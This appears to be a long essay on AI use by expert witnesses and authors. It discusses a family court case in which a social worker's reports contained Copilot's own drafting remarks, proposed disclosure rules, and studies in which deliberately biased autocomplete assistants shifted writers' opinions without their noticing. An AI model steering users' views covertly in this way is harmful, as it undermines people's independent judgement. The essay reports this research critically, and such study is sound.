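Her first assessment did not mention AI. In the second, in reply to questions, she said that she had made limited use of Microsoft's Copilot and had not used it to analyse the family's situation. She also said that she had checked the reports herself and accepted full responsibility for their contents. Yet later reports contained Copilot's remarks about its own drafts. One remark was that a version was "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination", because it separated facts, analysis and recommendation without overstating the evidence. Another was that the wording kept the tone "balanced and analytical".

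### What the leftover remarks prove

Anyone who read a report before filing it would take out sentences like these, so The Transparency Project reasonably infers that she had not checked the later reports. Her statement may have been true when she made it, since it came before the reports containing the remarks. But the court could not tell from it whether she would read the next report. An expert can sincerely accept responsibility for a draft she has hardly read, as the bridge engineer who skimmed did.

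The social worker had accepted blame as fully as a court could ask. But to be answerable for the opinion, she also had to be able to defend it, and nobody can prove that by saying so in advance. Her declaration established whom to hold to account, but it was not evidence that she had exercised any judgement.

The remarks are weaker evidence about where her opinions came from. She may have interviewed the family, reached her recommendations, written a long draft, asked Copilot to shorten it and pasted in the reply unread. The recommendations would then have been hers, even though she had not checked the text. But the remarks make it hard to believe that Copilot only tidied her language. Halving a report and avoiding overstatement require judgments about what the court doesn't need to know and how strong the evidence is. The court appointed an expert to make those judgments because it had to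 decide whether a relative could safely raise a traumatised child.

It is also unclear who chose cross-examination as the standard. The social worker may have asked for a version that would survive it, or Copilot may have offered the comment unprompted. Either way, it is a poor standard for an expert. A report can be hard to attack because it is right, or because it leaves out everything an opponent could use.

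If she had deleted only the remarks, the reports would have been no more or less reliable as a guide to the children's future, but the court would have had less reason to doubt them. Most experts who sign drafts without reading them will presumably leave no such traces, particularly if their software stops adding comments.

### The judge's line

Judge Flexman, who heard the case, saw no significant problem with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or to correct grammar and spelling. He called its use for language and presentation "low risk" and noted that Copilot was a closed and secure tool that would not publish the family's details.

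AI's influence on the content was different. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge found AI had influenced a significant part of the social worker's report, and that he therefore could not give her evidence considerable weight. The case thus lost much of what an independent expert is supposed to add. Giving the evidence less weight seems better suited to the problem than the blanket exclusion in the Minnesota deepfake case. The court might still find what a relative told the social worker useful, even if it could not tell which of the judgements about that relative were hers.

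The judge also found a duty to disclose in the existing rules. Experts in family cases must account for any third party's involvement in compiling a report, and he said that this could apply to AI. A court needs to know which parts of a report depend on work the expert did not do, whether a trainee or a program did it. If he is right, family experts don't have to wait for a new rule before they disclose.

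His view of transcription may be too relaxed. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports that social workers' use of such tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". The Transparency Project describes the problems that JUSTICE, a law reform charity, found with one tool: nobody keeps the original recordings, the tool tends to fill gaps, and a social worker who gives evidence months later may not recognize the written version of a meeting. Suppose a father says "I'm trying to stop drinking" and the transcript reads "I've stopped drinking". An expert could reason carefully from that transcript and still reach a conclusion based on something nobody said. She would probably notice the mistake if she read the transcript the same afternoon, but not if she first read it months later.

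### Witnesses, experts and advocates

By the time of the hearing, several bodies were working on rules for AI. Judge Flexman discussed guidance that the Academy of Experts, a professional body, published for expert witnesses in January 2026. The guidance lists ways an expert might use AI, starting with self-education, such as asking it to explain a technical concept connected with the case.

The main proposals for the civil courts of England and Wales come from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. Its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) set out interim proposals in February, and a final report followed in October. Both treat people differently depending on what they are signing.

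| Who signs | Proposal in February 2026 | Recommendation in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness of fact, for trial | A declaration that AI did not generate, alter or rephrase the evidence | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert | The expert explains every use beyond administrative ones such as transcription, and names the tools | The expert declares any use that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |
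| Advocate | A named lawyer takes professional responsibility, with no declaration | The same, with no general duty to name tools |

A witness of fact tells the court what she saw or heard, such as how a collision happened. The court wants this in her own words because her wording helps show what she remembers and how sure she is. For the same reason, lawyers who prepare trial statements in the business courts must avoid questions that suggest the answer.

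*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a criminal case, which the civil proposals would not cover. A police officer gave Copilot the transcript of an interview with a victim and asked for a statement that would secure the highest possible sentence and "make a judge or reader weep". The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the victim had not chosen the emphasis. Disclosing the use of Copilot would not have repaired the statement, because the court would still have lacked the victim's own account. A witness of fact therefore has to declare that AI did not shape the evidence at all.

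An expert gives the court a conclusion and the method used to reach it, which others can test. The Civil Justice Council accepted in February that expert evidence may include AI-generated material, as long as the expert identifies and explains it. For instance, a fire investigator might use software to simulate how smoke spread through a building, and the other side's expert could then examine the simulation's assumptions. So an expert's declaration describes what AI did instead of stating, as a witness's does, that AI wasn't used.

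Nobody relies on an advocate's belief. A skeleton argument, the written outline of one side's case, is as good as the law and evidence it cites, which the judge and the opposing lawyers can look up. Lawyers who mislead a court also face discipline and sanctions. The interim report added a practical reason for not making lawyers declare their use of AI: it is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be difficult to say when a lawyer has used it, and a declaration could lead to more questions and delay. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the final report kept this approach and left lawyers responsible for accuracy under their existing duties.

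Taking responsibility for a text is therefore enough for only one of the three groups, advocates, because their readers can judge an argument without knowing who thought of it. An expert like the one in Cornwall also has to have done the thinking herself, because the court depends on what she noticed in a family's home and how she interpreted it.

The rule for experts became narrower between February and October. The interim report proposed that experts explain every use of AI except administrative ones, although it also said it was difficult to see why they should necessarily disclose AI research. The final version applies only where AI generated or influenced the substance. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the working group, discussing witness statements, said it was concerned with the result, not the tool that produced it.

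The narrower test is hard to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' complaints that nobody knows what counts as "influencing" evidence, and that even routine preparation and research might count. The same doubt applies to an expert who follows the Academy's first suggestion and has an assistant explain a concept, since the explanation may well influence her opinion, as a textbook's would.

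The committee that writes the civil courts' rules has yet to act on these recommendations. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, told a conference of expert witnesses in November 2026 to start disclosing anyway. In her speech, which So reports, she said the key risk was the erosion of independent judgement and "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". She advised experts to find out, when they accept a case, whether they may use AI, and to discuss any intended use with their instructing solicitors.

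### Answers an expert could recognize

Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, has suggested a simpler test for when to use AI. (He is the judge who put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment because he already knew the answer.) Local Government Lawyer quotes him as saying that AI can be handy for reminding you of something you had forgotten, but that it is "a poor and unsafe tool" for answering a question when you don't know the answer and "cannot recognise as correct" the one it gives.

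Birss's test allows questions you can't answer yourself, provided you can check the answer. Few people can work out in their heads which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051. If an assistant says 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm it. Similarly, the second bridge engineer had not rated the bridge before she saw the draft, but she could redo the calculation. A paragraph on whether a father's remorse is genuine is much harder to check. A social worker who has met him can compare it with what she saw, but one who has only read the file may find a false version just as convincing.

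Judges' use of AI to anonymize judgments passes the test. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* reports Birss's account of how it works. The judge writes the judgment as usual, the tool suggests changes, and the judge accepts or refuses each one and is responsible for the final version. A judge who sees a suggestion to remove the name of a child's school can tell at once whether it is a good one.

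An expert who recognizes an answer as correct believes it, so passing the test usually meets the first of the five conditions for owning an opinion. She also has a basis of her own if she recognizes the answer by reasons she could have used without the assistant. But an answer can look right only because it is well written or resembles something she once read, and then her basis is little better than the assistant's say-so.

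Grasping an answer requires more than recognizing it. Many people can pick the right answer in a multiple-choice exam but couldn't explain it. The Academy's suggestion of self-education is useful here. An expert who needs a concept explained doesn't yet know the answer, which at first seems to break Birss's rule, but she can check the explanation against standard works and try it on cases she already understands. By the end she may be able to recognize a wrong explanation, which she couldn't do when she asked. If she stops after reading the first reply, she is relying on an explanation she hasn't tested.

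Birss's test comes close to requiring openness to rejection, but it covers only the expert's ability to recognize a bad answer. The social worker in Cornwall would have needed only to read the page to see that a remark about cross-examination did not belong in her report. So she could have passed the test on those sentences and still have signed them. The test helps an expert decide what she can safely ask an assistant, but she still has to use her ability to recognize a bad answer when she reads the reply.

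An expert who recognizes a draft's answers as correct can also easily miss what it leaves out. Suppose a social worker's draft says that an aunt is devoted to the children, has a spare room and has twice failed to protect a child from a violent partner. An assistant shortens the draft and drops the last point. The social worker would correctly recognize every remaining sentence as true, but the court would get a very different picture of the aunt.

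Birss treats answerability separately from his test, saying that the judge is responsible for the final version. An expert needs to pass the test and also be answerable, since the Cornwall case shows that answerability achieves little without the first four conditions.

### Declarations that become formulas

The best argument for disclosure is that opponents can't ask about AI use they don't know about. The social worker explained her use of Copilot only when somebody asked. Disclosure also keeps things fair between experts, as the Civil Justice Council noted, because otherwise one side's expert may rely on a tool the other side has no chance to examine. It also gives experts a reason to make sure they follow a method they can describe.

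Experts want more direction. In a 2025 survey of 525 of them, 20 per cent said they had used AI in the role. Kennedys' *AI*, a law firm's summary, puts the previous year's figure at about 9 per cent and adds that 89 per cent wanted specific guidance. One expert in the survey had been instructed by a solicitor who insisted on supplying an AI-generated draft report. Law Gazette reports that Mr Justice Waksman called that "a gross breach of duty" by the solicitor, and was troubled that 14 per cent of experts said they would accept such an instruction. Under a duty to declare, experts who accepted one would at least have to admit it or lie.

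Admitting the AI's role would not make the opinion the expert's own, however. Suppose an expert writes that a solicitor's AI system drafted her report and that she agrees with it. This disclosure is useful because the court is not misled and knows how much to discount the report, but the court still lacks the independent opinion it wanted.

The main worry is that declarations will become boilerplate. Once most experts use AI, most reports may end with the same sentence, such as "I used AI tools appropriately and have verified the output." Careful and careless experts would both sign it, so a court would learn as little from it as the court in Cornwall did from the promise of responsibility. The social worker in that case had also disclosed limited use of AI, but the court learned more from the two stray remarks than from her disclosure.

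A declaration might also put candid experts at a disadvantage, because describing their use of AI in detail invites hostile questions that they might escape by saying nothing. The interim report raised a further concern that if lawyers have to name a tool, readers may think the tool is responsible for the content. Smith expects that experts will have to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She would have them describe their method and confirm that AI was appropriate for it. The confirmation could easily become boilerplate, but a description of method is harder to copy from one report to the next.

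On balance the recommended rule is worth having, provided courts insist on details somebody could check. An expert could write: "I interviewed the aunt twice and reached my recommendation before I used Copilot. It cut my section on her from twelve pages to six. I compared the two versions and restored the paragraph about her former partner." A lawyer could test each of these claims against the expert's notes, the dates on her files and the longer draft. If the expert had not compared the versions, she would have to do it now or invent an account that her own files might contradict.

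An expert can also lie in a detailed declaration, and some will have an assistant write it. But a lawyer who reads that a new version is half the length of the old one knows to request the text that was cut and the reasons for cutting it.

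## Writers whose opinions move with the assistant

A social worker who decides on her recommendation before opening Copilot can compare its draft with her own view. But many people write with an assistant from the start and work out what they think as they go. The finished text may then match the writer's opinion because the assistant has changed both.

### An assistant that took sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one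 group and criticize it for the other.

Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue for the side it favoured. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and their answers to a later survey differed too, which suggests that they weren't just accepting handy sentences to finish a paid task. In the survey, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

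The usual measure of such a shift is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which researchers conventionally call small. The percentages are more striking. Because assignment was random, roughly 35 in every 100 people in the favourable group would have said yes without the assistant. Of the 45 who did say yes, at least 10 did so because of the assistant, though nobody can tell which people those were.

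Most writers didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. Only 10 per cent of those whose assistant shared their view noticed, and only 30 per cent of those whose assistant opposed it. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument.

A limitation of the experiment is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before the task, and even those recollections differed slightly depending on which assistant participants had used.

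### Warnings that did not help

Several of the same researchers closed that gap in a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests, and others read the assistant's arguments as a list before they wrote. On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect.

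About 30 per cent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions also shifted. This comparison is less secure than the others because people chose whether to accept anything. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted less from it. If that happened here too, those who accepted nothing would probably be further from the assistant's side than average.

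For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, votes for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not. The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

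*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers replayed writing sessions to 19 people, interviewed them about what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had finished working out their own ideas, so they began judging the suggestions instead. Topics that came up in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

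Suppose an engineer is advising a road authority on whether to repair a rusting bridge this year or keep monitoring it. The assistant suggests a sentence about traffic disruption. She rejects it as exaggerated, then spends her next paragraph on how bad the disruption would really be. A warning that the assistant is biased might make her judge its sentence more harshly, but she still wouldn't write the paragraph about rust that she would have written without the suggestion. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, similarly argues that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that your sense of the problem has changed.

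### Remembering whose idea it was

A writer could correct for some of this if she remembered which ideas had come from the assistant. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether 184 people could remember this. Each participant came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, using a chatbot for half of the ideas. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later, they were shown the sentences and said whether they had come up with each idea, and worded each sentence, alone or with AI support.

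Overall, they were right about the source of 65.8 per cent of the ideas and 72.8 per cent of the sentences. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates for the four ways of working:

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

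People who took an idea from the chatbot and put it into their own words usually remembered it as their own, so they did worse than chance at identifying its source. They rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

The task made confusion likely, because people switched between working alone and working with the chatbot on dozens of ideas they had no reason to care about. An engineer would probably remember better who first mentioned a bridge's bearings. But people most often mistook the chatbot's ideas for their own when they had put those ideas into their own words, which is also what a conscientious expert does with an assistant's points in a draft. A declaration of AI use that an expert writes from memory is therefore weak evidence, even if she is honest.

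Forgetting where an idea came from doesn't by itself stop an expert from owning it. If she has read the inspection record on the bearings, her opinion of them is based on that record, no matter who thought to check it. She may, however, count one source twice. If she wrongly remembers thinking of the bearings before the assistant mentioned them, its draft will look to her like independent confirmation of her view.

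### Feeling like the author

People's sense that a text is theirs is also unreliable and can be wrong in both directions. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), two groups of 30 and 96 people used GPT-3 to produce personal texts such as postcards. They tended not to feel that they owned or had written the AI's text, but often put their names to it without mentioning the AI, which the researchers named the AI ghostwriter effect. Participants were more willing to regard the ghostwriter as the text's owner when they believed the ghostwriter was human.

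Signing a postcard that doesn't feel like your own writing is fairly harmless. The recipient still learns from the name who is thinking of them, much as voters learned from Kennedy's name whose policy they were hearing. An engineer who signs a letter that says "in my opinion" but doesn't feel like hers is in a worse position, because that feeling may mean she has no opinion of her own to report.

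People can also feel more ownership of a text without having contributed more to it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. They felt 0.85 to 1 point less ownership of the assisted texts on a seven-point scale, though the different kinds of document may explain some of the gap. For half of the participants, the assistant imitated a sample of their earlier writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, even though the share of AI text in their writing was about five percentage points higher. An assistant that sounds like the expert could therefore make her feel more like the author while she contributes less.

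The survey by Wei and colleagues gives a better idea of which feelings to take seriously. In August 2026 they asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. The 52 complete responses came mostly from highly educated, mid- to late-career people who used AI heavily. One respondent said of a disowned task, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Others disowned computer code they couldn't follow, or answers on subjects they knew too little about to judge. Those feelings match two of the conditions for owning an opinion, openness to rejection and grasp. Some respondents also said they came to own a piece of work by rejecting the AI's bad attempts at it.

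Yet only 42 per cent were sure they could have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63 per cent for the task they disowned. Some of the disowned tasks were routine emails that people could easily have written but didn't care about. One writer who couldn't draw owned the illustrations for her children's book. She could reasonably call them hers, because she knew what her story should look like and could reject a picture that got it wrong. An engineer may be just as proud of a finished letter, but if she can't check a calculation in it, she can't tell whether the answer is right.

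Writers' sense of authorship sometimes matches how they used the assistant. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied 302 people writing argumentative essays with a chatbot. They measured authorship both by how participants used the chatbot's output and by how far participants felt like the author and in control. Before each new request, participants also rated their confidence that they could finish the essay alone. That confidence generally fell during the session, while trust in the chatbot rose. People whose confidence held steady had more authorship by both measures. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the chatbot to edit the essay directly, whereas those who lost confidence and regained it asked more often for feedback.

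Losing confidence might lead someone to hand over the editing, or handing over the editing might reduce their confidence. It is unclear which came first. Either way, who wrote a text is only a rough guide to who owns the opinion in it. Participants in Williams-Ceci's experiment who accepted no suggestions wrote every word of their essays, and their opinions still moved.

### Belief offloading

Guingrich and colleagues call the process "belief offloading" when people use an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions for it in conversations with AI:

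- **Uptake.** The person comes to hold the belief partly because of what the AI system produced.
- **Formation.** The person endorses the belief, reasons from it or acts on it.
- **Integration.** The belief lasts, and continues to guide what the person thinks and does.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. He keeps shopping there and comes to see himself as a Waitrose sort of person. Given his own values, he would have chosen the cheaper Aldi if he had thought about it. If he had asked for a comparison of prices and quality and then decided for himself, he would have offloaded only the search to the chatbot.

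The writing experiments provide good evidence of uptake, and participants endorsed their shifted opinions, at least in a survey. Nobody has shown integration, because Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects. Guingrich and colleagues treat offloading as a matter of degree, so a shift that fades within days could still count as a mild case of offloading.

But a good teacher can also meet all three conditions. A pupil believes that whales are mammals because her teacher said so, repeats it in an exam and goes on believing it for life. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI system puts together or frames a claim in a way the user would not have done alone, rather than just passing on a belief that someone already holds. Good teachers do that too, and it is much of what makes them good. The conditions establish when a belief depends on an AI system, but not when that dependence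 means the belief is no longer the person's own.

### Teachers, books and autocomplete

Suppose the engineer had a lecturer who once investigated a bridge that failed at its bearings and constantly talked about it. Twenty years later, she always checks the bearings first but has forgotten why. The lecturer has shaped her opinions far more than an afternoon with autocomplete could. If influence alone were enough to make an opinion not one's own, she and everyone else would own hardly any of their professional opinions.

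It would be odd to say that her opinion about bearings stopped being hers on the day she forgot the lecturer, so going unnoticed probably isn't what sets the assistant's influence apart from his. Noticing an influence doesn't guarantee ownership either. A pathologist who knowingly accepts whatever a diagnostic system tells her does not own the diagnosis. Awareness is useful because it gives people a chance to check what has influenced them. The failed warnings suggest that it is often not enough, although being told that an assistant is biased is not the same as noticing that it has changed your mind.

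A more promising difference is that the assistant changes opinions without giving reasons. People who read the arguments as a list shifted less than those who saw them as autocomplete suggestions, so the arguments probably don't account for the whole shift. In the earlier experiment, the assistant's side was already stronger in people's first sentences, whereas Jakesch and colleagues would have expected persuasion by argument to build up gradually.

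Two of the three explanations Williams-Ceci offers in Dolan's article are that people may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, and that they may infer what they think from what they wrote. In either case, a person might believe that fracking is safe because she has just written that it is, which is not evidence about fracking. Her belief would then lack a proper basis, even if her essay made good arguments.

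The remaining explanation is that the assistant's side comes to mind more easily, which makes the case harder to judge. Suppose the engineer knows six good arguments for repairing the bridge now and six for waiting. The assistant's suggestions remind her of five arguments for repair and two for waiting. She weighs the seven fairly and recommends repair. She understands and could defend every argument that moved her, so nothing has bypassed her reasoning. But she has reasoned from a skewed sample, and her opinion falls short on openness to rejection because an expert should notice when most of the case for waiting is missing.

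Books and teachers can skew the sample in the same way, so autocomplete isn't a new kind of influence, but its skew is harder to correct. A reader can usually look up the views of a one-sided book's author, and can put the book down and read a reply. Autocomplete selects what to suggest while the writer is still deciding what to say, and most users in the experiments thought its suggestions were balanced.

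Teachers also change minds without giving reasons. A student may take up a theory because the professor was charming, then spend ten years testing it. By then the student believes it because of the tests, not the charm. As with the borrowed opinions discussed earlier, ownership depends on the person's current basis for the belief, so a writer can come to own an opinion that began with an autocomplete suggestion.

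Another proposal is that a person does not own an opinion if she would reject it on learning how she got it. This explains why hidden manipulation seems worse than teaching, since most people would be glad to learn that a good lecturer had shaped their views and annoyed to learn that a biased program had. In the second experiment, people learned right after writing that the assistant was biased, but this did not change their opinions, so by this test they might seem to own them.

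However, the participants had learned about the assistant, not about themselves, and most denied that it had influenced them. A better test would show each writer her answer from weeks earlier beside her new one, tell her which way the assistant leaned, and ask which answer she stands by. Her reply still wouldn't settle whether she owns the opinion, because people can invent reasons for a new opinion, and someone devoted enough to an adviser will endorse any influence the adviser has. People also reject good opinions for bad reasons. If the engineer learned that her habit of checking bearings came from a lecturer she despised, she might drop it out of spite, even though it was sound and she could defend it.

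When a writer learns how she got an opinion, she should reconsider it alongside the arguments she had missed. Whether she owns the opinion depends on how she would respond to those arguments, and her feelings about how she came to hold it are a poor guide to that.

### Experts in their own field

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public writing about subjects they had no special training in. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because they wanted one on which people's views weren't too entrenched. Both they and Williams-Ceci's team made their assistants lean strongly to one side and used models that are now several generations old. An expert using an ordinary assistant in her own field differs from those participants in all of these respects.

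If an engineer calculates a bridge's rating from the plans and gets 1.25, a sentence suggested by an assistant doesn't change the result. The experiments are more relevant where experts have to weigh considerations that no formula combines, such as when they decide whether to repair a bridge this year or whether an aunt could protect a child.

Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, found that people changed their opinions less on topics that require knowledge of chemistry than on general ones. This doesn't show that expertise protects people from changing their opinions, because the study compared topics, not chemists with everyone else. People may have kept their opinions on the chemistry topics because they couldn't follow the new information well enough for it to change their minds.

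Studies of professionals without AI are less comforting. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the false prices influenced their valuations as strongly as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement. In another study, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and they gave longer sentences after higher rolls.

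These experiments concern single numbers, so they don't show that an assistant's paragraph would sway an engineer in the same way. But they do undermine the claim an expert is most likely to make, that she would have noticed being swayed. Requarth says that nobody has tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their knowledge. He thinks scientists may be more resistant than the public, but not completely resistant.

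Research on professionals who use AI has mostly measured outcomes other than changes in their opinions. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers.

AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers', but on a later task without AI, mainly the senior lawyers benefited. This result is about drafting quality and doesn't show whether AI changed any lawyer's opinion of a patent.

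An engineering firm could test its own staff more directly. It could give its engineers the inspection file of a doubtful bridge, record their recommendations, and then have them write their reports with an assistant randomly set to favour repair or waiting. Any difference between the two groups would show how far the assistant had moved them. The firm could then tell the engineers that the main rust measurement was wrong. If an engineer had moved towards repair because of the rust and now changed her recommendation, she would still own her opinion, even though the assistant had influenced it. If she kept the recommendation and looked for another argument to support it, she would not own it.

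## Papers and proofs whose named author did not write them

Some people in the autocomplete experiments wrote every word themselves, and the assistant still changed their opinions. In research, by contrast, senior scientists often put their names to papers in which they have not written a sentence. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authorship Without Writing* that if these scientists are authors, a researcher who has a language model write the whole paper can be an author too.

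They compare two professors. Smith asks her postdoc, Charlie, to draft a paper, and gives him the basic idea for the thesis, a rough structure and some citations. She reviews the draft critically and has him make changes. Then she checks the argument, the citations and whether the paper adds anything to the field, and puts her name on it as senior author. Jones does the same work, but with a language model in place of Charlie. She signs as sole author and discloses what the model did.

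Smith is an author under the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many fields accept. An author must

1. contribute substantially to the work's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data,
2. draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content,
3. approve the final version,
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and see that any questions about its accuracy or integrity are resolved.

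A person can qualify as an author without writing anything, because critical review can take the place of drafting. A stricter rule would be hard to apply to modern science, where one 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccines had more than 15,000 authors. Since Jones did what Smith did, Hurshman and colleagues conclude that either Jones is an author or many senior scientists are not.

The argument covers only people who do all of Jones's work. Brian Earp, one of the paper's four authors, later posted an essay that Claude had written with minimal prompting and editing from him. In *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship* (2026), he called his role something like editorship, or "schmauthorship". Many of the academics who signed Merck's ready-made reviews would also have failed the ICMJE's first criterion.

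None of the four authorship criteria requires a person to believe the paper's conclusion. The religious physicists who confirmed a particle they did not believe in could meet all four, so a person can be an author in this technical sense without owning the conclusion.

### A junior colleague who can lose his job

Smith relies on Charlie for a lot that she does not check. If a reader asks why the analysis leaves out patients over 80, she can ask Charlie, who made that choice and remembers why. If he made it to improve the result, he may have trouble finding another job. He knows this, so he has a reason to be careful, and Smith therefore has a reason to trust him.

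Jones has no such colleague. She can ask the model why it left those patients out, but unless it kept a record of the choice, its answer may be a guess made after the fact. In the *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*, bioethics editors allow that AI may be able to explain how it created an article, but they think it lacks moral responsibility. For the same reason, Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, refuses authorship to AI systems that can carry out research independently. On this view, scientists who use such systems must oversee them, disclose the systems' contributions and answer questions about the research.

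Hurshman and colleagues accept that the two cases differ here. They say that because the model cannot be accountable for its part, Jones may have to vouch for the whole paper herself, and that if she does, she might in some sense be more of an author than Smith. This preserves the analogy, but Jones loses much of what makes senior authorship useful. Smith can sign a paper containing statistics she could not have done, because a colleague answers for them. Jones has no such colleague, so she can sign only what she can check.

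The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the ICMJE asks too much of human teams as well, since no single person can answer for everything in a large medical study. But a large team can at least have someone to answer for each part, while a paper by one person and a model has no one to answer for the model's part.

A known track record, like blame, can justify relying on a contributor. Jones could rely on a model's statistics if she knew how often the model got that kind of analysis right, as a pathologist can rely on a diagnostic system.

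Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, reports in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that some people now submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week, on a wide range of topics. Suppose each paper has 60 references and it takes 20 minutes to check that a reference supports its claim (both figures are invented). Someone submitting three papers a week would need 60 hours to check the references, which would leave little time to think about the arguments.

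Schuklenk nevertheless thinks editors should stop asking who wrote a manuscript, because they have no reliable way to find out. He thinks they should instead ask for a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who faces professional consequences if they are not. That is a sensible rule for an editor, but a guarantor can accept the consequences without checking the paper, and authors who already sign for their references don't always look at them. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of stories about problems in published research, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

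### Evidence about evidence

Schuklenk notes that many journals hide authors' names from reviewers because who wrote a paper is irrelevant to its merits. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks authorship does affect whether anyone should spend time on a paper. In a July 2026 blog post, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he argued that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions.

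A sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but readers have limited time and often can't judge the details outside their own specialism. Schwitzgebel argues that they need some evidence of an argument's quality to decide whether it deserves their attention, and that an expert having produced the text is such evidence. He says this would hold even if a language model had produced exactly the same words.

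He gives two main reasons. The first is that human experts "think differently and better" than language models, and their choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. The second is that agreeing with a text as you read it is very different from producing it, because it is easy to accept an approximate word that is already on the page. Koki Kato, who uses AI to write papers in English as a second language, describes a related problem on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog. AI sometimes improves Kato's writing but makes the argument worse.

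The claim that experts think better than models is quickly becoming outdated, and readers of Daily Nous disputed it at the time. The point about nodding along would hold even if models became better philosophers than people, because readers would learn less about what an author thinks from a paper the author only approved.

Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters any more whether a human wrote the paper. Another commenter answered that even the best journals publish papers of very uneven quality. How much authorship still matters after review depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that 40 in 100 papers written by experts are worth reading, but only 10 in 100 of those that experts merely approve. A journal accepts half of the worthwhile papers and 2 per cent of the others (all the figures are invented). The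 share of published papers worth reading is then

20 / (20 + 1.2) = 0.94 for papers that experts wrote

5 / (5 + 1.8) = 0.74 for papers that they approved

so review narrows the gap considerably without closing it. With stricter reviewers it would nearly vanish.

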